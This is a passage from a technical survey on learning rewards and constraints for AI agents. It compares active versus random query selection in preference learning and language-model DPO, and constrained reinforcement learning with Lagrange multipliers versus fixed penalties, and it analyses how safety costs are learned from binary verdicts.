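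These results are weaker evidence about random choice than they seem, because some of the competing methods differ from DUO in more than their queries. They were designed to improve exploration or to make more of each label. DUO also asked its questions over a longer period, because the grouping left fewer for each session. When Feng and colleagues gave the other methods a similar schedule on the four-legged robot, all of them improved, though DUO stayed ahead. Removing one part of DUO at a time gives more direct evidence. Each part contributed to the result, including choosing queries by uncertainty.

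They also had one person, who already knew the task, teach the robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. After 150 answers, the robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. This shows that DUO can work with a human teacher, but one participant is too few to measure its advantage over PEBBLE.

More recently, *LEMUR* (2026) studied agents that learn from several simulated teachers with conflicting preferences. It compared random pairs with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large, and the uncertain pairs gave only a modest gain. It concludes that, for a fixed budget, the amount of behaviour in each query matters much more than the choice of segments.

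### A third fewer labels for a reward model

Developers of language models usually have a large pool of replies and send them out for labelling in batches. A rule that scores each pair separately and takes the highest scores will tend to fill a batch with copies of the same pair, a problem that does not arise when an algorithm asks one question at a time. Take the earlier pair of clips, for which one plausible reward function predicts 90% and the other 10%. One answer provides 0.53 bits of information about which function is right. If a batch contains two copies of this pair, their scores add up to 1.06 bits, which is more than the 1 bit of uncertainty there was to begin with. The second answer adds only 0.21 bits, assuming that the expert's mistakes are independent.

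Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found this with human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. The training pool held 92,858 comparisons but only about 14,000 different posts. When they picked each batch by mutual information alone, only about 70% of its posts were distinct. The resulting reward model needed as many labels as one trained on random pairs, which matches an earlier negative result by Gleave and Irving.

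Their remedy, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score:

$$\text{score} = I(y;\theta \mid Q) + \beta\, e(x).$$

Here $e(x)$ is high if few of the posts already chosen resemble post $x$ in the language model's internal representation, and $\beta$ sets how much weight $e(x)$ gets. After each choice, the algorithm updates $e(x)$ but not the mutual information, so it can fill a batch quickly. With this method, nearly all batches contained no repeated posts.

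BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict human comparisons of Reddit summaries equally well. On summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data, it needed 68% fewer. Both figures are averages over five runs using a base model with seven billion parameters. With models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the saving on Reddit was almost the same, at 31 to 33%.

This is good evidence that the method saves labels, because people provided the labels and the random baseline used the same pool. But Melo and colleagues measured only how well the reward model predicted answers, and left training policies with it to later work. They also warn that the method may favour nonsensical requests, which the language model can represent as varied.

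Ji, He and Gu reported in 2024 that ADPO, a variant of DPO, saves more, matching ordinary DPO with about half the queries. As Melo and colleagues describe it, ADPO makes an optimistic estimate of the gap in reward between two replies and selects the pairs with the smallest gap. The largest saving for DPO so far comes from rules that select the pairs with the largest estimated gap.

### Large gaps instead of uncertain ones

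*ActiveUltraFeedback* compared selection rules on about 60,000 requests. For each request, 30 open-weight language models wrote a reply, and a rule picked two for labelling. A large language model, instead of human judges, scored each reply for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed the instructions. The resulting comparisons were used to train an eight-billion-parameter model by DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each policy score is the average of four tests, covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general quality.

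| How the rule picks two replies | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two replies that could each be the best (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One that could be the best, one that could be the worst (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest gap that the uncertainty allows (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One from a large model, one from a small model (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

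*ActiveUltraFeedback* treats differences of at least 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison clearly harmed the policy and did not significantly help the reward model. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which look for large gaps in quality, did much better than random choice on both. DPO produced better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 of their comparisons than with 60,000 random ones, which is the basis for the claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. The reward model needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full set without active selection. That is a third fewer, similar to BAL-PM's reduction on Reddit.

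Little of the gain for policies depends on uncertainty, as the last row of the table shows. DeltaQwen measures no uncertainty and uses no labels. It pairs a reply from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's reply is better. Its policy had the highest average score, mostly because of one of the four tests. DeltaQwen did poorly as a source of data for reward models and when other algorithms replaced DPO.

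A large gap between the two replies helps a policy for a reason that has little to do with learning the reward. DPO makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less so. If both replies are good, it makes a good reply less probable for the sake of a small difference. If only one is good, both changes are useful, even when the reward model could have predicted the human's judgement.

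The method saves labels but not computation, because 30 models had to write a reply to every request. Its lead was also smaller with two algorithms related to DPO. Random pairs did remarkably well with those algorithms, but only when there were many pairs.

### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) gives the clearest negative result. It compares choosing pairs at random with choosing them by an active rule in online DPO, where the current policy writes new replies throughout training and a judge labels some of them. The experiments used four models with up to seven billion parameters, and judges ranging from a small, weak reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5. Both methods had the same labelling budget and 625 training steps, with three runs per setting.

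The active rule had no consistent advantage. Random pairs led to a higher win rate against the starting model in 17 of 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. With GPT-5 itself as the judge, the win rate was 54.7% for random pairs and 49.0% for active ones. A cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the model took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random pairs.

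Win rates can mislead here because the same judge supplied the labels and graded the results. In one run, the replies of Gemma-2B, which Oh and colleagues describe as the weakest model, shrank from about 206 characters until all 16 sampled replies were empty by step 500, yet the model's win rate under the judge had risen above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also tested the models on seven standard benchmarks of general ability.

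On these benchmarks, the active rule sometimes helped. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless with a safety-oriented judge, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs and stayed level with actively chosen ones. With the weak judge, it fell by 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with actively chosen ones. Oh and colleagues conclude that active choice may prevent collapses in fragile models, but that this benefit rarely justifies the computing time.

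Even this benefit is uncertain, because there were too few collapses to tell whether the rule prevents them. Of the 27 combinations, six lost more than nine points of average accuracy with random pairs, and three did with active pairs. Results within these combinations vary so widely that one collapsed run out of three probably accounts for most of each fall. In one case, a three-billion-parameter model lost 9.4 points with active pairs but gained 1.1 with random ones.

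### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what "active" means. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested first picks the requests for which the policy's replies are most unpredictable, and then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward that the policy implies. Neither step measures uncertainty about the reward. With an implied gap of 3, the policy already gives the reply it ranks higher a 95% chance of being preferred. If the judge agrees, the gradient with respect to the gap is only 0.05 in size, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no gap. The rule may therefore pick many pairs that hardly change the policy. The large gaps in *ActiveUltraFeedback* come from a separate reward model, so the policy need not have learned them yet. Nobody has tested whether this difference explains the conflicting results.

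The evidence on the effect of the score itself is stronger, because *ActiveUltraFeedback* changed only the selection rule and kept the requests, replies and judge the same. A test of IDRL on two simulated robots gave a similar result, with queries chosen to gain the most information about the reward doing no better than random ones.

There is also direct evidence that redundant batches cause failures. Melo and colleagues counted the repeated posts, and removing either part of their score made the results worse. Feng and colleagues found that grouping similar pairs also helped. But variety has to be of the right kind. The rule in B-Pref that spread queries over different states brought no gain, and Feng and colleagues suspect that such rules select many kinds of bad behaviour that all have similar rewards.

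The pool of replies limits what any selection rule can achieve. If the quality of 30 replies follows a normal distribution, the best and worst lie about 4.1 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for a random pair. Choosing pairs with large gaps can help a lot when the replies come from 30 models of very different ability. In online DPO, all the replies come from one model and are probably more alike, so the same rule helps less. Oh and colleagues suggest a related reason, that replies from the current policy are already so relevant that a random pair is informative enough. Neither study varied only the pool, so both explanations remain guesses.

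Oh and colleagues also suspect that strong pretrained models leave little for selection to improve. The evidence is mixed. On their largest model with their best judges, random pairs did about as well as actively chosen ones, but they tested nothing above seven billion parameters. BAL-PM's label saving did not shrink when the base model grew to 140 billion parameters. Both findings may be right, since BAL-PM trained reward models and not policies.

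The least tested explanation is that people cannot answer the questions an algorithm finds most informative. Feng and colleagues object to choosing pairs by entropy for this reason, since two clips with a predicted preference near 50% are often equally good. A synthetic oracle can compare such clips exactly. B-Pref and DUO included simulated experts that made mistakes or gave more weight to the end of a clip, but these errors followed a formula and did not come from fatigue or confusion. BAL-PM used real human answers, but people had given them before the algorithm selected anything, so nobody had to answer a long series of hard comparisons.

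The driving study by Myers and colleagues is an exception. People answered questions that a simulated car chose as it drove, and for people who cared most about speed, these questions worked better than randomly timed ones. But choosing between two actions of a simulated car is easy. It is still unknown whether people would give equally useful answers when comparing thousands of pairs of long replies that are nearly tied.

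## Constraints compared with penalties in the reward

So far, the reward function has included a penalty for breaking a rule, and the car weighs this penalty against progress. A designer can instead leave the rule out of the reward and state it as a constraint.

### A limit on the expected cost

The standard model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Besides the reward function, it has one or more cost functions $C_1, \ldots, C_K$, each with a limit $d_k$. A cost function might give 1 for every step in which the car is too close to the vehicle ahead and 0 for every other step. The agent looks for the policy that solves

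$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run. A policy is *feasible* if it stays within every limit, and an infeasible policy does not count as a solution, however high its return. With penalties, the agent maximises $J(\pi) - \sum_k w_k J_{C_k}(\pi)$, and the designer chooses the penalty weights $w_k$ before training.

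Suppose a car can take a fast route, which earns 10 points and breaks a traffic rule once, or a slow route, which earns 6 points and breaks no rule. The limit is 0.5 violations per drive on average. If the car takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected return is $6 + 4p$ and its expected number of violations is $p$. The best feasible policy therefore takes each route half the time and earns 8 points on average.

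No penalty weight reliably produces this policy. With a weight of $w$, the fast route is worth $10 - w$, so the car always takes it if $w$ is below 4 and never takes it if $w$ is above 4. At exactly 4, every mixture of the two routes is worth 6 points, so the best feasible policy ties with the policy that breaks the rule on every drive.

If the fast route becomes worth 20 points, the critical weight rises to 14. With a weight of 5, the car used to stay on the slow route, but now it takes the fast route every time. The limit needs no adjustment, and the best feasible policy still takes each route half the time.

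The choice between routes is random because the constraint limits an average. Roy, Girgis and colleagues point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that constrained problems, unlike ordinary ones, in general require policies that choose at random. A limit on the average also permits a violation on every second drive, so a designer who wants fewer violations has to set a lower limit.

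### How a Lagrange multiplier finds the weight

Lagrangian methods keep the penalty but adjust its weight during training. The adjustable weight $\lambda_k$ is the *Lagrange multiplier* of constraint $k$. The agent trains as usual on the reward minus the weighted costs, and after each round of training the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,[J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k]\big).$$

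The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. Setting the step size $\eta$ to zero gives a fixed penalty.

Suppose the multiplier for the two routes starts at 0, with a step size of 0.6. The car takes the fast route and exceeds the limit by 0.5, so each round raises the multiplier by 0.3. After 14 rounds the multiplier reaches 4.2 and the car switches to the slow route. The multiplier then drops to 3.9, the car switches back, and it keeps alternating between the two routes. If the fast route now becomes worth 20 points, the multiplier climbs to about 14 without the designer adjusting it, but this takes about 30 rounds, and the car breaks the rule in each of them.

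The alternation gives the right average, but a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets a car that always takes the same route. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that classical Lagrangian methods can fail to find the best policy for this kind of reason. To fix this, they include the multipliers in the state, so that the policy can respond to them, and keep updating them while the agent is running. They prove that the agent's actions then follow the best policy.

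Oscillation also occurs in larger problems. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that multipliers overshoot and oscillate, which makes agents violate their constraints during training. The ordinary update only adds up past violations, so Stooke et al. added one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. This damped the oscillation but gives the designer more settings to choose. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the multiplier oscillates if its step size is too large, and training is slow if it is too small. A high starting value makes early exploration safer but can keep the agent from completing its task. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more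 general controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, but it has so far been tested only in simulation.

Adjusting the weight automatically still seems easier than guessing it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared the two approaches on a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. They also used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, and 15 of those runs reached the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but each attempt takes a full training run. In another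 of their examples, finding the right weight took seven runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one.

They also describe a problem that no penalty weight can solve. The task is to choose an angle between 0 and 90 degrees that minimizes the cosine while keeping the sine at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. A penalty on the sine always leads to 0 or 90 degrees, and even at the critical weight, only these two angles tie. A Lagrangian method with damping found the right angle for every limit they tried, but without damping the method does not converge on this problem.

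### One, two and three rules

A single penalty weight can be found by trial and error, but several weights have to be tuned together. Roy and colleagues studied this with a video-game character that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each of these three requirements, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination.

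| Requirements | Combinations tried | Combinations that met all requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many, with weights from 0.1 to 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 (4%) |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The rows differ in how hard the requirements are as well as in how many there are. Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal, and all seven weights met that requirement. The second requirement is harder because the lava often lies in the way. Each combination had only one training run, and a second run might have turned a few failures into successes. But an engineer searching the 343 combinations would still have found nothing usable.

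Roy and colleagues then added limits on the agent's speed and on the time it spent off the ground, for a total of five constraints. A Lagrangian method had completed the task while satisfying each constraint when it was the only one imposed. With all five together, the agent satisfied the constraints but did not learn to reach the goal. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without breaking a constraint.

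They solved this by making success a constraint too, requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of runs. The multiplier of this constraint grows as long as the agent fails to meet it, which gives the agent a reason to pass through policies that break other rules on the way to a better one. With this addition, the agent completed the task and met all five constraints on average over five runs. It learned faster when the same multiplier also increased the weight of the main reward, which gives some credit for every step towards the goal. The method also handled four constraints on a much larger map with buildings and uneven ground, using up to 50 million training steps.

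This is good evidence that the constrained method handles more rules than a grid of fixed weights does. The agents with five constraints trained for 10 million steps and those with fixed weights for 3 million, so longer training may explain part of the difference, but the whole grid search with three penalties used about a billion steps in total.

A smaller study also supports adjustable weights. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), an agent with learned multipliers violated its temperature limits less than agents with several fixed weights, but it still violated them early in training, before the multipliers had grown.

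*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further than the success constraint of Roy and colleagues. It sets the reward to zero and describes a robot's whole task through constraints, whose weights the algorithm tunes. The designer no longer chooses weights but must express every part of the task as a requirement with a limit.

### Asking about an unknown constraint

A programmer wrote the cost functions in all these experiments. Writing a cost function for a comfortable drive may be as hard as writing the reward, although a related part of the task, such as travel time, is easy to write down. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) study this situation in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*. The reward is known, and the algorithm learns about the unknown constraint by asking.

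The algorithm chooses from a finite list of candidates, such as ready-made controllers for a car, each described by a list of features $x$. The reward $\theta^\top x$ and the cost $\phi^\top x$ are weighted sums of these features, and the algorithm is given $\theta$ but not $\phi$. It can try a candidate in a simulator and get a noisy answer about its cost. Candidates may violate the cost constraint during these trials, but the final recommendation must satisfy it.

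Their method, Adaptive Constraint Learning or ACOL, keeps a confidence interval for the cost of every candidate. With the limit set to zero, a candidate is almost certainly acceptable if its whole interval lies at or below zero, and almost certainly unacceptable if the whole interval lies above. The algorithm also ignores candidates that earn less than the best one already known to be acceptable. For example, it might have these four controllers:

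| Controller | Reward | Interval for the cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Unacceptable |
| B | 8 | −0.3 to 0.2 | Undecided |
| C | 6 | −0.5 to −0.1 | Acceptable |
| D | 5 | −0.4 to 0.6 | Irrelevant, since C is acceptable and earns more |

D has the most uncertain cost, but only B can still change the recommendation. Like IDRL, ACOL chooses queries that help it decide what to recommend, so here it chooses those that reduce the uncertainty about B. It stops when no remaining candidate could change the recommendation. If B turns out to be acceptable, ACOL recommends B, and otherwise C.

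Lindner and colleagues prove that the recommendation is correct with high probability. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of queries is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d}{C_{\min}^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C_{\min}$ is the distance between the limit and the cost of the candidate closest to it. In the worst case no algorithm can do substantially better. When many candidates are irrelevant to the choice, ACOL needs far fewer queries than this. In one artificial problem, adding irrelevant candidates did not increase its queries, while methods that spread their queries over all candidates needed more and more.

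Because of the square in the formula, borderline candidates take many answers to settle, as near ties do in comparisons. In the driving tests the answers were binary, and a synthetic oracle called a controller with cost $\phi^\top x$ unacceptable with probability $(1 + \phi^\top x)/2$. It gave this answer 55% of the time at a cost of 0.1 and 52.5% of the time at a cost of 0.05, and the second case takes about four times as many answers to settle.

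In the driving simulator, ACOL needed about 100,000 answers to find the best controller with a guarantee, fewer than the other methods with guarantees. At four seconds per answer, a person would need 111 hours. A simpler version with narrower confidence intervals, tuned by the researchers, needed about 1,000 answers, or just over an hour. It has no guarantee, but in these tests it always found the right controller unless the intervals were too narrow.

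### A new goal and a blocked road

Lindner and colleagues also tested whether a constraint remains useful when the task changes. In the basic scenario, a car had to hold a target speed on a three-lane road with one other car. The cost was a weighted sum of six violations, such as leaving the road, driving backwards and getting too close to the other car. In the second scenario, the car had to pull over to the right instead. In the third, the goal was the same as in the basic scenario, but three vehicles blocked the road.

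The car did not pull over in the second scenario with a penalty weight chosen for the basic scenario, because the penalty was too strong for the new reward. In the third, it tried to drive between the vehicles to keep up its speed. The constrained car pulled over safely and stopped before the blockage. When Lindner and colleagues tried many weights, each scenario needed a different one. Even the smallest weight that kept the car within the limit gave a lower reward than the constrained solution.

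The simulated driving test works like the two-route example. A new reward or new surroundings change the critical weight but not the limit. Both cars used the true cost function rather than a learned one. One car treated it as a constraint and the other as a penalty. The result therefore supports using a correct cost function as a constraint, but does not show how well a learned one transfers. ACOL's estimate in particular may be poor for behaviour that matters only under a new goal, because ACOL stops as soon as it can choose among the current candidates.

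The tests also had just one constraint. The six violations shared a single limit, so the car could offset more of one with less of another, and somebody had to set their relative weights. Lindner and colleagues expect their method to extend to several constraints with separate limits, but their analysis does not cover that case.

### When a penalty is enough

Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints but recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold. For example, a penalty weight can directly express the trade-off of a passenger who likes a quiet ride but would accept some noise to arrive earlier. Penalties also work in convex problems, a mathematically well-behaved class, if the designer knows the right weights, but deep learning problems are rarely convex.

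A penalty can also enforce a strict ban. If the limit in the two-route example is zero violations, every weight above 4 leads to the best policy, and a weight of 1,000 still works if the fast route is worth 20. This requires a route that never breaks the rule, and a huge penalty can cause problems in training. Knox and colleagues warned that an agent that is still learning to drive may learn to stay parked if the penalty for crashing is huge.

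Constraints also have a weakness, which is that they give an agent no incentive to stay further below the limit, even when it easily could. Suppose the slow route is worth 9.9 points instead of 6. The constrained car still takes the fast route, and so breaks the rule, on half its drives, for an average gain of 0.05 points per drive. Any penalty weight above 0.1 would prevent this. A designer who wants as few violations as is reasonable, and never more than a certain number, could combine a limit with a small penalty.

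A limit may also be impossible to meet. If roadworks add one violation to both routes, no policy stays within 0.5 violations. A car with a fixed penalty weight of 5 would still choose the slow route as the less bad option, but the constrained problem has no solution and the multiplier rises forever. When Roy and colleagues trained a neural network agent that was forbidden to touch the ground, the multiplier kept growing, the policy updates became larger and larger, and performance collapsed. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the multipliers so that the weights of the reward and all the constraints add up to one. This keeps training stable, but the agent still cannot meet an impossible constraint. Ramirez and colleagues see some use in a multiplier that never stops growing, because it is often a sign to the designer that the constraint cannot be met.

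Even when a constraint is feasible, a policy that satisfies it in training may violate it in use. Ramirez and colleagues point out that penalties have the same problem. Constrained training also takes longer, because the multipliers have to adapt. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considers the extra time worthwhile because constraints avoid repeated redesign of the reward, and recommends them as the default.

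Someone must still choose the limit, which can be hard when the cost has no natural unit. Roy and colleagues describe researchers who first trained an agent without constraints to see what costs were typical. Their own cost functions are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, so the average cost is the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour. A designer can then write "in lava at most 1% of the time" without knowing the scale of the reward, though Roy and colleagues concede that not every requirement can be written this way.

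A stated limit also makes it harder to weaken a rule without anyone noticing. Ramirez and colleagues argue that raising a limit from 1% to 5% is a visible change that others can question, whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm can estimate an unknown limit along with the cost, so nobody has to name a number. The expert instead sets the limit implicitly by judging which drives are acceptable.

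## Why many constraints are hard to learn from binary labels

In the driving simulator, the expert judged a single constraint, and the algorithm knew in advance which features that constraint depended on. Real driving involves dozens of constraints, on speed, distance, right of way and more, and an expert who calls a drive "safe" or "unsafe" judges all of them at once. This creates four difficulties: violations are rare, an "unsafe" label does not show which constraint the car broke, comparisons reveal little about how bad the worst drives are, and the agent may sacrifice anything that the fitted reward function leaves out.

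### Violations that nobody has seen yet

An algorithm cannot learn a constraint from verdicts until some drive has broken it. Suppose the car breaks each constraint in 1% of its drives. The chance that $n$ drives contain no violation of one given constraint is $0.99^n$, which falls to 5% at about 300 drives. With 20 independent constraints, the chance that $n$ drives contain at least one violation of each is

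$$\big(1 - 0.99^n\big)^{20},$$

which reaches 95% at about 594 drives. Twenty times as many constraints therefore require only twice as many drives.

The expert has to watch many more drives when violations are rare. If the car breaks a constraint in one drive out of 1,000, seeing a violation with the same probability takes about 3,000 drives, and at one in 10,000 it takes about 30,000. One such constraint requires more drives than 19 others that are each broken in 1% of drives. One example is also seldom enough to learn from, and seeing ten violations with that probability takes about 1,600 drives even at a 1% rate.

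Violations become rarer still during training, because the agent learns to avoid the ones it knows. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot that learned to handle most of the safety-related requests in their collection. From the second round on, they used red-teaming to find requests that still produced harmful replies. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) train computer-use agents, which are language models that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They added fake dialogs, phishing pages and similar traps to 914 ordinary tasks. Such traps make violations frequent enough to learn from, but they cover only the violations that somebody has thought of.

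Violations can also be too common. In the driving tests of *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, the untrained car drove so badly that an evaluator judging long segments would have called every one unsafe. If a car has an independent 5% chance of breaking some rule at each step, only about 0.6% of its 100-step segments are safe, so the algorithm has almost no safe examples for comparison.

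### One bit for twenty constraints

An "unsafe" label could mean that a drive broke any combination of the 20 constraints, which makes 1,048,575 possible explanations, but most of them are unlikely. If each constraint is broken in 1% of drives, independently of the others, 18% of drives are unsafe, and 91% of those break exactly one constraint. The algorithm therefore usually has to choose among only 20 explanations.

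A verdict carries at most one bit, and in this example it carries 0.68 bits on average because most drives are safe. Twenty separate verdicts, one for each constraint, would carry 1.62 bits, so merging them into one loses more than half of the information. All of the loss comes from the unsafe drives, because a "safe" verdict shows that the drive broke none of the 20 constraints at any step, while an "unsafe" verdict does not show which constraint the car broke or when.

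As with comparisons, the algorithm can narrow this down if the same behaviour appears in several drives, but several sets of constraints may fit all the data equally well. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) point this out in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* for agents that learn from safe demonstrations. They add that searching all combinations of possible constraints for the right set is intractable. They estimate how safe each individual state is instead of trying to reconstruct the constraints.

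### From a verdict on a segment to a cost for each step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* also gives every step its own cost, but learns it from verdicts. In its method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback or RLSF, the evaluator calls a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. Let $p_t$ be the estimated probability that step $t$ is safe. The probability of a "safe" verdict is then the product of these numbers, and the loss for one segment is

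$$-\sum_t \log p_t \ \text{ if safe}, \qquad -\log\Big(1 - \prod_t p_t\Big) \ \text{ if unsafe}.$$

This loss matches the evaluator's rule exactly, but it fails on long segments. An untrained network might give every step a 50% probability of being safe. Over 20 steps, the product of these probabilities is about one in a million. The network already predicts "unsafe" with near certainty, so an "unsafe" verdict has a loss of about 0.000001 and hardly changes any parameter. Beyond about 150 steps, the product is too small for the 32-bit numbers that many neural networks use, and the computer rounds it to zero.

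RLSF therefore replaces the loss for unsafe segments with

$$-\sum_t \log\big(1 - p_t\big).$$

The original expression is the loss for "at least one step is unsafe", and the replacement is the loss for "every step is unsafe". For two steps, each with a 50% chance of being unsafe, the loss rises from 0.29 to 1.39. The replacement loss is never lower than the original, because all steps being unsafe cannot be more likely than at least one being unsafe. The replacement removes the product, leaving an ordinary classification problem in which each step gets its segment's label.

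Many of these inherited labels are wrong, because most steps in an unsafe segment are usually safe. The method relies on these errors affecting only safe states, which can appear in both safe and unsafe segments. An unsafe state appears only in unsafe segments, so its label is always right. With enough data, the best estimate of $p$ for a state is the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments, and RLSF marks the state as unsafe if this share is below one half. A safe state that appears in six unsafe segments and four safe ones has a share of 0.4, so RLSF wrongly marks it as unsafe.

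The fitted cost function can thus overestimate the true cost but never underestimate it, so a policy that stays within the limit under the fitted function also stays within it under the true one. This guarantee assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes and has judged every state. The overestimate is certain to disappear only if the evaluator judges single steps.

The number of constraints matters more here than it did for rarity. Suppose a harmless state, such as driving straight on an empty road, occurs equally often in every drive. With 20 constraints, each violated in 1% of drives, 82% of drives are safe, so the algorithm correctly marks the state safe. With 69 such constraints, slightly more than half of drives are unsafe, so the algorithm marks it unsafe. Shorter segments would help because each contains fewer violations, but the evaluator would have to give more verdicts.

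RLSF was tested on 11 standard simulated-robot tasks, with six runs per task and a program as the evaluator. On seven of them, it performed at least roughly 80% as well as the best run of an agent that knew the true cost function. On a task that limits a two-legged robot's speed, it earned 2,783 points and broke the limit in 0.05% of steps, compared with 2,947 points and 0.16% for the agent that knew the costs. Two other methods, which imitate safe trajectories and avoid unsafe ones, did clearly worse, although they received a verdict on every trajectory.

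The fitted cost function also transferred from a simpler robot to a four-legged one. Averaged over three runs, the four-legged robot trained with it was at least as safe as one trained with the true costs, but earned fewer points (2.00 compared with 2.69 on one task, and 1.20 compared with 1.45 on another).

These results provide little evidence about learning many constraints. Where RLSF learned from one verdict per episode, the task limited either the robot's position or its speed. The evaluator had to judge every step on the harder tasks with several obstacles and in the driving tests, where the cost function depended on speed, position and distance to other vehicles. Judging every step removes the need to work out which step led to a verdict, but only a program can easily give that many verdicts.

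The overestimate can make the agent too cautious. On one such task, raising the limit by a fixed amount improved the return. But the guarantee no longer holds if the increase exceeds the overestimate, and nobody knows the size of the overestimate in advance.

### When the worst drives look only slightly worse

Fitting a cost function with the Bradley-Terry model leads to the opposite error. A constraint limits the average cost, which a few terrible drives can determine. Comparisons show that these drives are worse than the others, but not how much worse.

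If we measure each drive's cost relative to the limit, negative costs are safe. In an example with 100 drives, 90 have a cost of −5, nine have a cost of 5, and one ends in a pile-up with a cost of 595. The average is 1.9, so the policy breaks the constraint. A fitted function that gives the pile-up a cost of 8 and is otherwise exact correctly ranks every drive and classifies it as safe or unsafe. But its average is −4.0, so the policy wrongly appears to be well within the limit. Training does little to correct this, because at a predicted cost of 8 the model already assigns the "unsafe" label a probability of 99.97%, and the gradient on that prediction is almost zero.

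Li and colleagues argue that such distributions are typical of safety costs, because one violation tends to set off others. A robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to hit the next one. They change the loss for unsafe trajectories by adding a dead zone of width $\delta$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)\big) \quad\longrightarrow\quad -\log \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau) - \delta\big),$$

where $\hat C(\tau)$ is the predicted total cost. Training now pushes the cost of an unsafe trajectory above $\delta$ and not just above zero. At a predicted cost of 1, the push rises from 0.27 to 0.50 if $\delta$ is 1. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the predicted cost of an unsafe trajectory is higher after any number of training steps than it would be without the dead zone.

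The method also adds a term that favours variation among the predicted costs, to give the policy clear differences to learn from. It first trains the cost function on stored judgements, then corrects it with small batches of new ones while the agent learns. During this second stage, it adjusts $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the share in the new judgements.

The table compares the method with the plain Bradley-Terry model, RLSF and an agent that knew the true costs. It shows the average return and cost over five runs on the three navigation tasks, where a robot has to avoid obstacles.

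| Task and cost limit | True costs | Dead zone | Plain Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

The plain model exceeded the limit on all three tasks, and by a smaller margin on two of three tasks with a speed limit. RLSF stayed far below the limits but accomplished little. In the RLSF paper's own experiments, it earned 24.7 points on a similar Goal task with a limit of 40. The evaluator judged every step in that experiment, whereas Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's caution in the newer comparison to a cost function learned from segments. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the argument that inherited labels make an agent too cautious.

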